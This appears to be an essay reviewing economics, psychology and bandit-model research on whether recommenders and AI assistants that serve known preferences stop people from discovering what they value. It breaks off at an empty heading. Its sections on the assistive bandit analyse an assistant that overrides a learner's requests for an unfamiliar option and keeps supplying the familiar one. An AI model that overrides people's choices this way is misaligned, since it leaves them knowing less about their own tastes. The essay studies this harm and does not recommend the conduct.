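# Do Assistants That Serve Known Preferences Stop People from Discovering What They Value?

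## What it means to discover what you value

People often find out how much they like or value something by trying it, a process called preference discovery. They now find many of the things they might try through software. A recommender, such as those used by music and film services, selects or ranks items for a person, who still makes the choice. An AI agent makes the choice, or acts, for the person. Either can be a preference-exploiting assistant, a system that infers what a person prefers from past behaviour and mainly supplies more of it.

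Suppose a woman has listened to folk music for years. Her streaming service fills each morning's playlist with folk and similar music, and she enjoys nearly all of it. By the usual measures, the service works well. But she would also have loved qawwali, the devotional singing of South Asian Sufis, had she ever heard it. She feels no loss because she doesn't know she is missing anything. Do assistants that serve people's known preferences stop them from discovering what they value?

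Her case concerns taste, a liking for goods or experiences. The worry is more serious for values, which are what a person considers important in how she lives and would defend on reflection. Most of the evidence is about tastes, and whether people learn their values the same way is an open question.

### Exploring and exploiting

Exploration means choosing an option partly to learn about it, while exploitation means choosing the option that looks best given current information. Computer scientists study the trade-off between them with the bandit problem, a model of repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser can learn only by trying them. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, so the options are called arms. The standard measure of performance is regret, the payoff lost by not always choosing the best arm. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell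 and colleagues (2019) calculate regret by multiplying the number of times each arm is pulled by the gap between its average payoff and the best arm's, then adding the results.

Suppose an evening of folk is worth 6 points to the listener on average and an evening of qawwali would be worth 8. If she listens only to folk for a year, her regret is 2 × 365, or 730 points. If qawwali were worth only 3, she would lose 3 points by spending one evening finding that out. The loss from a bad trial is usually small compared with the loss from never trying something better, which can grow indefinitely. Some regret is unavoidable, though, because for any strategy there are payoffs that make expected regret grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

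Salon's *AI is turning you basic* (2025), a commentary by researchers, raises this worry and reports an informal test. The researchers set up a ChatGPT assistant for a customer who had bought Nutty Coconut ice cream 70% of the time and split the rest evenly among three other flavours. They asked it for the next 100 picks, and all 100 were Nutty Coconut. Without the assistant, the customer would have chosen another flavour about 30 times. The test shows a striking loss of variety, but it is weak evidence about discovery because the customer already knew the three flavours that dropped out. The shop sells 31 flavours, and the customer wasn't trying the 27 unfamiliar ones before using the assistant either.

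### Discovered, constructed and changed preferences

The standard bandit model assumes that each arm has a fixed average payoff, which exists before anyone measures it. That is a large assumption to make about what people like.

The economist Charles Plott named the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*. Each person has coherent preferences that early choices may fail to show. Choices in unfamiliar tasks can be biased, but with enough incentive and experience people arrive at "considered choices" that reflect their stable underlying preferences. In *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, Chapman and Gneezy (2024) give the example of someone who dislikes the idea of raw fish but finds sushi delicious at the first bite. Under Plott's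 hypothesis, the liking was already there, so one bite is enough to discover it. Other discoveries take longer. Skiing, for example, frightens most beginners, who may need lessons before they can find out whether they enjoy it.

The psychologist Paul Slovic gave a very different account in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). He reviewed evidence that preferences are often constructed, meaning that people form them while choosing or while being asked for them, with no settled answer beforehand. One of his main examples is a pair of bets that he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered to people on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Each is worth exactly 9 chips on average. People chose the two about equally often. But when they had to name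 a minimum selling price, about 88% priced the long shot higher, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. Which bet these people preferred depends on whether one asks them to choose or to name a price, and it is hard to see what hidden fact about them would settle the matter.

Plott's supporters can reply that economists eventually eliminated these reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But people who are penalized for being inconsistent may learn to be consistent without discovering what they wanted all along. And when Sugden and three colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis around the turn of the century, violations of standard choice theory often persisted after repeated, paid experience.

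Most plausible positions lie between the view that people discover their preferences and the view that they construct them. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, hold that people construct their preferences when a domain is new to them and settle into stable ones with experience. A first-time parent, for example, cannot say whether a heavy pushchair is better than a light one until they have carried a heavy one around. Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, argues that people also have "inherent" preferences that context does not determine, and that these matter most when people experience the thing itself. A reply to Simonson, *Preference construction and preference stability*, points out that constructed preferences can also be stable, so stability alone cannot settle the dispute. If Simonson is right, the discovery account should work better for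 songs, films and food, which make up much of what recommenders supply, than for casino bets.

Preference change is a real shift in what a person likes or values, rather than a better estimate of it. Coffee is the usual example. It tastes bitter at first, but with repetition people get used to the bitterness and come to associate the taste with the lift from the caffeine. Some end up enjoying the taste for its own sake, and we can explain this without supposing that they secretly liked coffee from the start.

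Although these accounts are distinct in theory, they are very hard to tell apart in a person's behaviour. Suppose a listener skips an unfamiliar album in the first week and plays it daily by the sixth. Perhaps she listened to it properly and discovered that it suits her, or perhaps hearing it so often changed her taste. She may have had no view until a friend asked what she thought, and her answer became her view. Or she may not much like the album and just puts it on while making breakfast. The service's log would be identical in every case. Chapman and Gneezy propose a thought experiment for one such ambiguity, in which a person is offered a magic button that delivers the outcome of an activity without the activity. A coffee drinker who would press it for the caffeine has not come to like coffee. Play counts don't show whether a listener would press such a button.

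A log of unchanging choices is no easier to interpret. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) observe in *Preference Discovery* that a person who stops trying new things also stops learning, so her choices look stable whether or not she knows her own preferences. The difficulty is partly one of principle. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite a formal proof that no observer can work out both a person's preferences and how rational she is from behaviour alone, without adding normative assumptions.

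Psychologists ran into the same problem in the laboratory. For half a century they asked people to rate a set of items, choose between two they had rated alike, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tended to rise and the rejected one's to fall, which researchers took as proof that choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), showed that this pattern could appear even if preferences had not changed. Say the listener rates two albums 7 out of 10, picks the second, and later rates them 6 and 8. Because ratings are noisy, her choice is evidence that she liked the second album slightly more from the start, and the later ratings may only reflect that. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated participants whose true preferences never changed and still got the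 classic result.

One remedy is a control condition in which people give both sets of ratings before they choose, so that the choice cannot have caused any difference between the ratings. Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies that had dealt with the problem and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, down from 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and got 0.40. So choosing probably does change liking modestly. But Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found no such effect in a large preregistered experiment with real-money lotteries, so it may not do so everywhere. They looked only at first choices in which one lottery was plainly better, so people had no trade-off to weigh. Researchers needed a purpose-built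 control condition to tell whether a choice had revealed a preference or altered it, and an ordinary streaming log has no such control.

### Two learners

In Izuma and Murayama's simulation, the experimenter learns something from a choice, but the simulated participant does not. Recommenders and assistants are designed the same way, with a user's choices providing information to the system but not to the user.

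Chan and colleagues model the discovery of what you value with a robot that helps someone arrange a desk. In each round, the person asks for an arrangement, the robot decides which one to carry out, and the person finds out how much she likes the result. The robot sees what she asks for but not how much she likes what she gets. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021) similarly describes a recommender that receives only a yes or no to each suggestion, while the user alone knows how good the item turned out to be. System learning means that the system gets better at estimating what suits the person, and personal learning means that she gets better at estimating it herself.

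A robot can learn what a person values without the person learning it herself, as one of Chan and colleagues' proofs shows. Suppose an arrangement turns out either good or bad each time it is tried, and the person follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift. If the last arrangement was good, she asks for it again, and if it was bad, she asks for a different one at random. On her own she never improves, because she keeps no tally of past results and goes on picking inferior arrangements at a steady rate. But a repeated request means that the last result was good and a switch means that it was bad, so the robot can reconstruct every payoff she has had and apply the best possible bandit strategy on her behalf. Together they do as well as an ideal learner would. The robot ends up with an excellent estimate of which arrangement suits her, while her rule retains only whether she liked the last one.

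Measured by payoffs, she is clearly no worse off, because she has a better desk than she would have managed alone. She is at a disadvantage only if the robot goes away, or if she has to say what she wants to someone who has not been recording her requests.

Real people remember more than that, but they can still stop learning what they like. If the service offers the listener only folk and she accepts 95 songs in 100, its predictions are accurate, but neither she nor the service has learned whether she likes qawwali. Her memory may make this worse. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* develops the idea that people learn their own preferences partly by observing and explaining their own choices, as they do with other people's. If the listener looks back on a year of folk and concludes that she is a folk person, she is relying on a record that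 the service's selections helped to produce.

### The argument in four premises

The worry can now take the form of an argument.

1. People learn some of what they value by trying things.
2. Recommenders and assistants reduce or narrow what people try.
3. The trials lost are ones that would have taught people something.
4. Nothing else makes up the loss, such as information from the system, other people or reflection.

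So people end up knowing less about what they value.

"Less" means less than the same people would have known with a different system, or with none. The premises also all have to be true of the same people and the same kinds of thing. For example, if a service narrows what sixty-year-olds listen to, but they settled their musical tastes decades ago, premise 2 may be true of them while premise 3 is false.

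The argument works best if people already have preferences and discover them by trying things. If people construct their preferences instead, not trying something leaves a preference unformed or shaky, and "knowing less" has to mean something like having fewer settled views. If trying things changes people's tastes, the listener who never hears qawwali may not be mistaken about herself. She lacks a taste she would have acquired, which could well be a loss but isn't ignorance.

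Each premise needs different evidence. To show that people learn what they value by trying things, researchers have to ask them how much they expect to like something, let them try it, and see whether their later forecasts improve. Ratings can change even without new experience, so a control group should rate twice without trying anything in between. Laboratory games can avoid this noise by assigning players hidden values for imaginary goods, but researchers who use them are assuming that there is a fixed preference to find.

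Whether an assistant narrows people's choices depends on what they would otherwise have tried, so the cleanest test is to assign people to different systems at random. The listener's history full of folk music proves little, because she might have chosen the same music without help. Individual diversity, meaning how varied one person's choices are, is also an unreliable measure of exploration. It can fall without any loss of exploration, as it did with the ice cream, and it can rise while someone switches among things she already knows.

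Premise 3 is harder to test because it concerns things people did not do. A viewer may have skipped a horror film because she knows she hates horror, or because she cannot tell whether she would like it. Only in the second case has she missed a chance to learn about her own taste, and that matters only if what she learned could have changed her later choices. Viewing records do not show which reason she had. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a way to find out, by asking users of a film-recommendation site for their opinions of films they have not seen.

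Testing premise 4 requires measuring what people know about their preferences at the end, however few things they tried. Recommendations can themselves be informative. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) models a recommendation as information about how much an unsure user would value an item, and compares her choices with those of a user who gets no recommendations. In the model, a user without recommendations may, if she is cautious enough, keep choosing similar items even after bad experiences with them, because what she knows feels less risky. However, Hoeffler and Ariely found that preferences settled fastest in people who had to face real trade-offs between options, and an assistant that chooses for people removes those trade-offs. A direct test would give unfamiliar things to people who had spent months with a preference-exploiting assistant and to people who had not, and compare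 how well each group predicted how much they would like them.

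## How people learn their tastes by trying things, and where they stop

If an assistant leaves people knowing less about their own tastes, the size of the loss depends on how much they would have learned without it. An assistant that gets in the way could do real damage if people would otherwise discover nearly everything they like, but it would do less if they would have stopped looking early anyway.

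### A shop full of invented fruit

Delaney and colleagues used a shopping game to measure how far people get in learning their tastes. In February 2018, 646 people in the United States played it online. The shop sold bread, which was always available and always worth 65 points, and ten fruits with made-up names. Each fruit had a fixed, hidden value for each player, between 50 and 80 points. Players started with a rough guess at each value, which the software made by adding a random error to the true value. The error was up to 25 points either way for some players and up to 49 for others.

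In each round a player had either three or six units of money to spend, and everything cost one unit. Five of the fruits appeared in about half the rounds and the other five in about a quarter. Once a player bought a fruit, the software replaced her guess with the true value and displayed it from then on. Some players played 10 rounds and others 20. Every thousand points earned them a dollar.

These games make learning one's tastes about as easy as it could be. Players find out how much they like a fruit by buying it once, they don't forget, and the tenth is as good as the first. Yet most people in the shorter game, and about half in the longer one, left at least one fruit untried.

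Leaving some goods untried is often harmless, because it doesn't matter which of two bad fruits is worse. So Delaney and colleagues used several measures of how much a player has discovered. Full discovery means having tried every good. Full relevant discovery means having tried every good that is truly better than the bread, after which mistaken beliefs can no longer make the player worse off. Full voluntary discovery means having tried every good she has any reason to try, given her current beliefs. For a short-sighted player, that is every fruit whose value she first guessed to be above 65.

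| Share of players who, by the end, had tried | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| every good | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| every good that was better than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
| every good that looked better than bread | 59.4% | 89.3% |
| every good that looked better, but not every good that was better | 35.5% | 32.8% |

The last row, which matters most here, shows that about a third of the players had run out of fruits that looked worth buying but had not tried at least one that was better than the bread. Doubling the length of the game hardly changed that share. A far-sighted player would also have sampled some unpromising fruits to learn about them, and if we count only people who had done that too, the share falls to about 12%. But most players seem to have been closer to short-sighted. Three quarters of those in the longer game tried nothing new in the last five rounds, though by then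 they had little time left to benefit from a discovery. Bad luck with the stock explains only some of the gaps in what people tried, since 85% of players saw every good at least once.

The mistakes that survived were mostly underestimates. Suppose a fruit is worth 60 and a player's first guess is 80. She buys it and corrects her mistake. Now suppose a fruit is worth 75 and her first guess is 55. Bread gives her 65 for certain, so she doesn't buy the fruit and goes on believing that it is worth 55. In the first round, players' guesses were about right on average. By round 20, they were underestimating the fruits they still hadn't tried by 15.34 points on average, which is a lot when the true values span only 30. A guess changed only when a purchase corrected it, so the gap arose because players had tried the fruits they overrated and left the underrated ones untried.

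The same thing could easily happen with music. A listener who wrongly expects to love bluegrass will soon find out, but she may never discover that she likes qawwali if she expects to dislike it. In a 2017 version of their theory, Delaney and colleagues predict that as people gain experience, they become less likely to choose something new but more likely to be pleasantly surprised when they do.

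To an observer, these players would have seemed to know what they liked, even though about four in ten of them never tried every fruit that was better than bread. In rounds 2 to 6 of the longer game they corrected about one value per round, and by rounds 15 to 18 they corrected fewer than one every ten rounds. They also contradicted their earlier choices less often as the game went on.

The mistakes reduced players' earnings only a little. In the final round, players earned 90.7% of the maximum possible in the shorter game and 95.4% in the longer one. Those percentages slightly overstate how well they chose, though. No fruit was worth more than 80, so someone who bought only bread would have scored at least 81%. Delaney and colleagues expect larger losses with houses, jobs and life partners, which people cannot sample in small amounts to see whether they like them.

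### Why a sensible person stops

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, argue that people will never learn some of their preferences, because trying a new thing means giving up something else. This doesn't require anyone to be lazy or confused. In a 2018 version of the model, Delaney and colleagues imagine a perfectly rational shopper called Alice, who knows exactly which of her tastes she has yet to learn. She tries an unpromising item *i* only if

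U − Uᵢ < δ × φᵢ

Here U is the most enjoyment she can expect today if she ignores what she might learn. Uᵢ is what she expects if she buys just enough of the item to learn whether she likes it and spends the rest of her money as well as she can. The left side is therefore the enjoyment she expects to give up today by experimenting. On the right, φᵢ is the improvement she expects in her later choices, and δ, which is between 0 and 1, is lower the less she cares about the future. The improvement can't be negative, because if she dislikes the item she never has to have it again.

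Suppose the folk listener gets 6 points from an evening of folk and expects only 4 from an evening of qawwali. She thinks there is a 10% chance that qawwali would be worth 8 to her, and that otherwise it would be worth less than folk. If she tries it, she expects to lose 2 points tonight. She also has a 10% chance of gaining 2 points on every later evening, which is an expected gain of 0.2 points per evening. If she cares equally about all her evenings, she should try qawwali as long as she has more than ten left after tonight. But if she values each evening at 90% of the one before, the expected gains from all her future evenings add up to at most 1.8 points, which is less than the 2 she expects to lose. She will then never try qawwali, however many evenings she has left.

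Whether Alice learns all her tastes depends largely on how much of something she has to consume before she learns anything about her taste for it. This minimum is a "nibble" in the model. Nobody can tell whether they like apples from a single atom of one. If they could, trying things would cost almost nothing and Alice would eventually learn all her tastes. On this account, music should be one of the easier cases, since a song takes a few minutes and a subscriber pays nothing extra to hear it.

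According to the 2025 theory, people are less likely to learn their preferences if they are impatient, averse to risk, poor or short-lived. They are also less likely to learn whether they like things that are rare, expensive, available only in large quantities, or unappealing at first compared with the alternatives. The results of the fruit game support several of these predictions. For example, 36.1% of the players with six units to spend tried everything, compared with 27.0% of those with three. The game did not test impatience or attitudes to risk.

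Uncertainty about an item can encourage people to try it or discourage them. If the item looks worse than the usual choice, more uncertainty makes it more worth trying, because it might turn out to be wonderful. If it looks better, more uncertainty may put a cautious person off.

Real players were also less calculating than Alice. People with 20 rounds had more to gain from experimenting early than people with 10, but they tried no more new goods in the first round. In about a fifth of all choices, players picked a good they had tried before even though one they knew to be better was on sale, though the difference was usually small.

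### Do real tastes work like this?

Delaney and colleagues invented the fruits and assigned their point values, so the game doesn't measure real tastes. They used invented goods so that everyone would start equally ignorant, nobody would get sick of fruit, and each choice could be compared with a known right answer. The game shows how much people choose to try when trying is the only way to learn, but it can't show that people learn their tastes by trying things, because the software guarantees that they do.

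The objection has more force against the exact percentages than against the lopsided errors, which require only that people have mistaken expectations and avoid what they expect to dislike. It is less clear how common such mistakes are with real goods. Delaney and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people predict their enjoyment fairly well when an experience is familiar and immediate, but also a good deal of evidence that they predict it badly in other cases. People can also learn about real goods from friends or from similar things they have already tried, whereas a player who bought one invented fruit learned nothing about the others.

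An experiment that economists in Paris published in 2026 used real music instead. The 140 participants, mostly university students, each made 50 choices. Each time, they picked one of four styles without knowing which track they would get, listened to a minute of it through headphones while facing a blank screen, and rated the experience on a 10-point scale. For 68 of them, the styles were pop/rock, classical, rap/R&B and jazz/blues. The other 72 chose between traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia, which they probably hadn't heard much of. To encourage honest ratings, the researchers gave everyone a recording of ten tracks, taken from whichever of five random sets that person had rated highest.

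The researchers then fitted a bandit model to the choices, in which each style is an arm. After each track, the model updates the listener's estimate of how much she likes the style:

new estimate = (1 − ρ) × old estimate + ρ × latest experience

The weight ρ that a listener gives to each surprise shrinks as she gets to know a style. After about six rounds, it was around 14% for African music and 8% for pop/rock. If she expected 5 points from African music and heard a track worth 8, her estimate would rise to 5.42, while the same surprise from a pop song would raise it only to 5.24. The model also allows for people tiring of a style as they hear more of it.

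To choose a style, the modelled listener adds a random amount to each estimate and takes the highest total. Without these random amounts she would always pick her current favourite, and the larger they are, the closer she comes to picking at random. The model fitted people's choices much better when it included this randomness and let it fade. The randomness started higher for the unfamiliar music but faded faster, halving about every 13 rounds, compared with about every 19 for the familiar styles.

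The raw choices show a similar pattern. People explored most in roughly the first 12 rounds, then narrowed their choices to fewer styles until round 25, when the narrowing stopped. Those with familiar music concentrated their choices much more than those with unfamiliar music. Over the whole experiment, 44.7% of choices with familiar music and 61.5% with unfamiliar music were not the style that the model predicted the person would enjoy most. Choosing at random among four styles would miss the best one 75% of the time. Some of these choices were exploration rather than mistakes.

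In the model, listeners' expectations of African music started 2.28 points away from their underlying taste and ended 0.43 away, and the gap narrowed for every other style too. This is weaker evidence than it seems that listeners learned what they liked, because the researchers never asked anyone to predict how much they would enjoy a style. The researchers inferred starting expectations from how often people said they listened to each style, then updated those expectations with the formula, which pulls any estimate towards experience whether or not the person has noticed anything.

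The choices are better evidence. People in the unfamiliar group started with no clear favourite, rated Asian music lowest, and ended up choosing it in only 18% of rounds, compared with 25% to 29% for each of the other three styles. That is hard to explain unless they learned something by listening.

The results also hint at the pessimism seen in the fruit game. Participants liked classical music and jazz, which they had seldom listened to before, more than their listening habits implied, and they liked pop/rock less. We would expect this if people had been avoiding classical music because they underrated it, but some may have had other reasons, such as not knowing where to start.

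People who explored more in the first 12 rounds gave higher ratings overall only if the music was familiar. With familiar music, they averaged 5.68, against 5.43 for those who explored less, partly because variety kept them from tiring of their favourites. With unfamiliar music, both sets of people averaged 4.87. The explorers had spent more time on music they disliked, and the others had tired of the styles they preferred. Among people given unfamiliar music, the model's measure of exploration was five times as high for those who scored highest on openness, a personality trait, as for those who scored lowest.

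Premise 1 seems fairly safe for tastes in music, even if people still had more to learn about what they liked after 50 minutes of listening. But the experiment made exploring unusually easy, because all four styles were on the screen in every round and nobody had to think of Asian music to try it. The folk listener has never come across qawwali, so she can't choose whether to try it.

### Does taste narrow with age?

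If people stop trying new things once they learn what they like, their tastes might narrow over a lifetime. Music services have listening records that go back far enough to check this. In *Soundtracks of Our Lives*, Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues (2025) used listening histories from Last.fm, where people log the music they play. They report that younger users listen broadly to current popular music, while older users have "more elaborate and personalized listening habits".

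The University of Gothenburg's *We get less favourite songs as we age* went further in publicising the same research, which covered 15 years, more than 40,000 users and 542 million plays. It says that listening broadens as teenagers become adults and then narrows, with older people repeatedly returning to the songs of their youth while still taking up some new music. Alan Said, one of the researchers, remarks in it that most 65-year-olds don't set out on a journey of musical exploration. But *The Soundtrack of Aging in a Zero-Click Culture* (Dinerstein, 2025) reports that the listeners were aged 10 to 64 and that the diversity of artists people played rose in middle age and then levelled off, a much less dramatic change than a steady narrowing.

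In *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify*, Mok, Way and colleagues followed 100,000 paying American users from 2016 to 2019, through 8 billion plays. Older listeners explored more but had less diverse tastes. For every 100 plays, people aged 18 to 24 heard about 16 different tracks, and people aged 55 to 64 heard about 26. But the younger listeners' tracks were less alike, judging by which songs Spotify users tend to put on the same playlists. An older listener might play dozens of folk songs that are new to her account, while a younger one plays a few very different songs over and over.

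The ice cream test showed that diversity is an unreliable guide to exploration. Counting new tracks is also unreliable. Mok and colleagues count a track as a discovery the first time it appears in a user's record, so when someone first streams an album she has owned since 1975, every track on it counts as a discovery even though she has learned nothing about her taste.

Even if taste clearly did narrow with age, several things could explain it. Older listeners may have tried a great deal and found out what they like. They may also have less free time, or less appetite for novelty, which declines with age in some personality studies. According to the theory of preference discovery, people with fewer years ahead also have less to gain from finding a new favourite, so they have good reason to stop exploring whether or not they know their own tastes. Some of the differences between 60-year-olds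 and 20-year-olds may have nothing to do with ageing, because the two groups grew up with different music.

Recommenders may also be partly responsible. The Last.fm histories include plays from services such as Spotify, which had been suggesting music to many of these listeners. Spotify's own records separate programmed plays, which the platform selects, from organic plays, which the listener or other users select. But a listener may search today for a song the platform introduced her to last year, so even her organic plays don't show what she would have listened to without the platform.

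## How a helper can stop a person from learning

With a mathematical model, researchers can see what someone would have tried without a recommender by running the same simulated learner with and without a helper. The assistive multi-armed bandit, which Chan and colleagues illustrated with the robot that arranges a desk, is the model that most closely fits the worry.

### Giving people what they ask for most

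As with the desk, the person asks for an option, the robot decides which one to carry out, and only she finds out how good it was. She bases each request on the options she has had so far and how much she enjoyed each one.

The two of them share the aim of keeping regret low:

R(T) = Σₖ (μ* − μₖ) × Tₖ(T)

Here μ* is the average payoff of the best option, μₖ is the average payoff of option k, and Tₖ(T) is how many times the robot has carried out option k by round T. Regret is based on the option the robot carries out, even when she asked for a different one. A person and robot are consistent if their average regret per round shrinks to zero, so in the long run she almost always gets the best option.

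Suppose the person already knows what she likes and only slips now and then. Her requests follow fixed odds, and she asks for the best option more often than any other. In their first proposition, Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can then keep total regret finite, however long the two go on, by always supplying whatever she has asked for most. The slips are independent of each other, so the chance that they outnumber her good requests falls exponentially as the requests pile up. Expected regret never exceeds

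Σᵢ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²

where f* is how often she asks for the best option and fᵢ is how often she asks for inferior option i. Say an evening of qawwali is worth 8 points to the listener and an evening of folk is worth 6, and she knows this but asks for folk by mistake on one evening in ten. The bound is 2 / 0.4, or 5 points over her whole life. On her own, she would lose 73 points a year.

The third proposition extends this to anyone who asks for the best option most often in the long run. Eventually the best option becomes her most frequent request, and from then on the robot supplies nothing else. The proposition doesn't necessarily cover people who are still learning, even though a good learner ends up asking for the best option, because a learner's requests depend on her experience, which the robot now controls.

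Chan and colleagues' fourth proposition is about a greedy learner, who always asks for the option with the best average so far. She has two options and at first knows the value of only one. If the robot supplies the option she has requested most often, the two of them can fail permanently. Once she asks for the known option and the robot supplies it, she learns nothing, so she asks for it again. Each request adds to the count that the robot goes by, so it keeps supplying the known option in every later round. The second half of the proof shows that this happens with positive probability, because the unknown option may do badly in its first few tries.

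Slips average out with more data, but a learner's mistake persists because each new request rests on the same few early experiences. If those experiences were unlucky, a robot that counts a thousand such requests as separate evidence will give them far too much weight.

But a greedy learner often gets stuck even without help. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives the standard example: someone tries each option once, the better one fails and the worse one succeeds, and she never tries the better one again. If the options succeed 70% and 60% of the time, this happens to 18% of people. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) summarises proofs that such failures remain quite likely even when learners start with many tries of each option, or are mildly optimistic or pessimistic about options they haven't tried enough. So the fourth proposition shows that the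 robot doesn't save a greedy learner, but it doesn't show that the robot harmed her. To show harm, we need a learner who would have recovered without the robot.

### An illustration with two options

Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.5, and the person knows this. Option B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise gives nothing, so it is worth 0.7 on average. The first time she tries B, she gets nothing. Her average for B is now zero, so she prefers A.

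But she picks at random in 10% of rounds, and half of those picks are B, so she retries B about once in 20 rounds. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves that occasional random choices like these are enough to correct a greedy learner's mistakes, because the learner keeps trying every option and the averages approach the true values. Here, she prefers B once its successes outnumber its failures, which takes five more tries on average, or about 100 rounds. She may have another run of bad luck and go back to A for a while, but she recovers in the same way. Over the first 1,000 rounds, she loses about 35 points compared with someone who knew from the start that B was better.

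If she now has an assistant that treats her requests for B as slips and always supplies A, she never has a second experience of B, and her average for it stays at zero. She loses 0.2 points a round for as long as she has the assistant, or 200 points over 1,000 rounds. A short trial would make the assistant look harmless, because she asks for B only once in 20 rounds. In the first 20 rounds, the assistant lowers her total by only about 0.2 points, since she would have had A in 19 of them anyway.

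The assistant's records look the same as they would if it were doing its job well. Someone who has tried B a hundred times, rightly thinks it worse than A and picks at random in 10% of rounds would also ask for A 95% of the time. She needs the assistant to correct her requests for B, but someone who is still learning about B needs it to grant them.

Overriding a learner does much more harm than failing to correct an experienced person's slips. Suppose B is worth 0.3 to the experienced person. Overriding her slips gains her 0.2 once in 20 rounds, or 0.01 a round. Overriding the learner leaves her about 0.19 a round worse off in the long run than letting her find out about B. An assistant that cannot tell which of the two it is serving should override only if there is at least a 95% chance that the person already knows what she likes.

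By contrast, a person who never experiments asks for A every time after B first fails, and she loses 0.2 a round with or without the assistant. The assistant doesn't cause this loss, but it doesn't fix it either. She knows as much as she would have with no assistant, but less than she would have with a better one.

Chan and colleagues' second proposition shows that a better robot is possible for anyone who asks most often for the option with the best average so far. The robot supplies her most frequent request in most rounds, but occasionally it supplies an option regardless of what she wants, taking the options in turn. It might do this in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which adds up to 100 times by round 10,000, or 1% of rounds. The number of these tries grows without limit, so her averages approach the true values even if she never experiments herself. Their share of all rounds shrinks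 toward zero, and so does the average reward she loses to them per round.

Real people probably fall between the person who never experiments and the one who never stops. The music listeners in Paris chose partly at random, but less so over time. As experiments become rarer, people take longer to recover from a bad first impression, and an assistant that blocks experiments does less additional damage.

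The example is least realistic where the assistant openly overrides the person. Someone who asks for B and gets A will notice, and may well switch the assistant off. Recommender systems rarely refuse a request, but one that ignores a single play of an unfamiliar song and fills the next playlist with the usual music treats that play as a mistake, much as the assistant treats the request for B.

### Poor learners who are easy to help

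The fifth proposition, the win-stay-lose-shift result described earlier, shows that people who learn well on their own don't always do best with a robot. Someone who follows that rule never improves alone, but her requests reveal every payoff, so she and the robot together do as well as an ideal learner.

Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can't reliably identify the best option unless the person's requests carry enough information about it. In their simulations, the more information a learner's first five requests carried, the lower the regret with help, with a correlation of −0.82. People who sometimes choose at random are harder to help because their requests reveal less about what they have experienced, but randomness is also what helped the person in the illustration.

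The simulations lasted 50 rounds and had four options, each giving a reward of 1 or 0. For each kind of simulated person, Chan and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the robot, then paired every robot with every kind of person. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no help.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot trained on that kind of person | Robot trained on someone who already knows her preferences |
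|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Leans towards options that might turn out well, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-ideal learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the right robot, the win-stay-lose-shift learner's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the near-ideal learner on her own. With the robot that took her to know her own preferences, it was twice as high. That robot also made three of the other four learners worse off than if they had had no help. (Even the right robot slightly hurt the near-ideal learner, because its training was only approximate.)

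The error starts when the helper interprets the learner's choices. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues used a learner's first five choices to estimate the payoffs. For the learner in the top row, assuming that she already knew her preferences gave a worse estimate than ignoring her choices.

All this supports the worry, with one important exception. The learner who gained even from the wrong robot follows a rule that Chan and colleagues included because researchers use it to model how humans play bandit games. If real people are more like her than like the other learners, assuming that they already know what they want may do less harm than the rest of the table suggests. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple rules in place of real human behaviour.

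In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested 52 real people on a game with six slot machines, played 30 pulls at a time. Before each pull, the player named a machine, saw which one a program would choose, and then picked freely. Unlike the robot in the assistive bandit, the programs had access to the payoffs. People playing alone had an average regret of 23 and the best program had 22, while people paired with that program had lower regret than either. But a program that did better by itself wasn't always a better partner. One that mostly repeated the best machine so far had a regret of 36 by itself, against 23 for a more exploratory program, yet people did about equally well with both.

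Players switched to the program's suggestion only about 4% of the time, but the suggestions still affected what they chose later. People playing alone took 5.4 pulls on average to choose a machine that the best program would have suggested, while people who saw its suggestions took fewer than two. So a recommender may change what people explore even if they seem to ignore it. However, the experiment measured winnings, and players weren't asked what they had learned about the machines.

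Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, relaxed the condition that only the person sees the outcomes. Their robot also sees what type of outcome occurred, though not how much the person values it, and it corrects for her excessive caution. In simulations where the risky option was better, her average return rose from 82 to 84, which could have been chance. Where the safe option was better, it fell from 161 to 159, so correcting a bias doesn't always help the person. Seeing more of the outcomes didn't make the robot much more useful here.

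### Working out which part you liked

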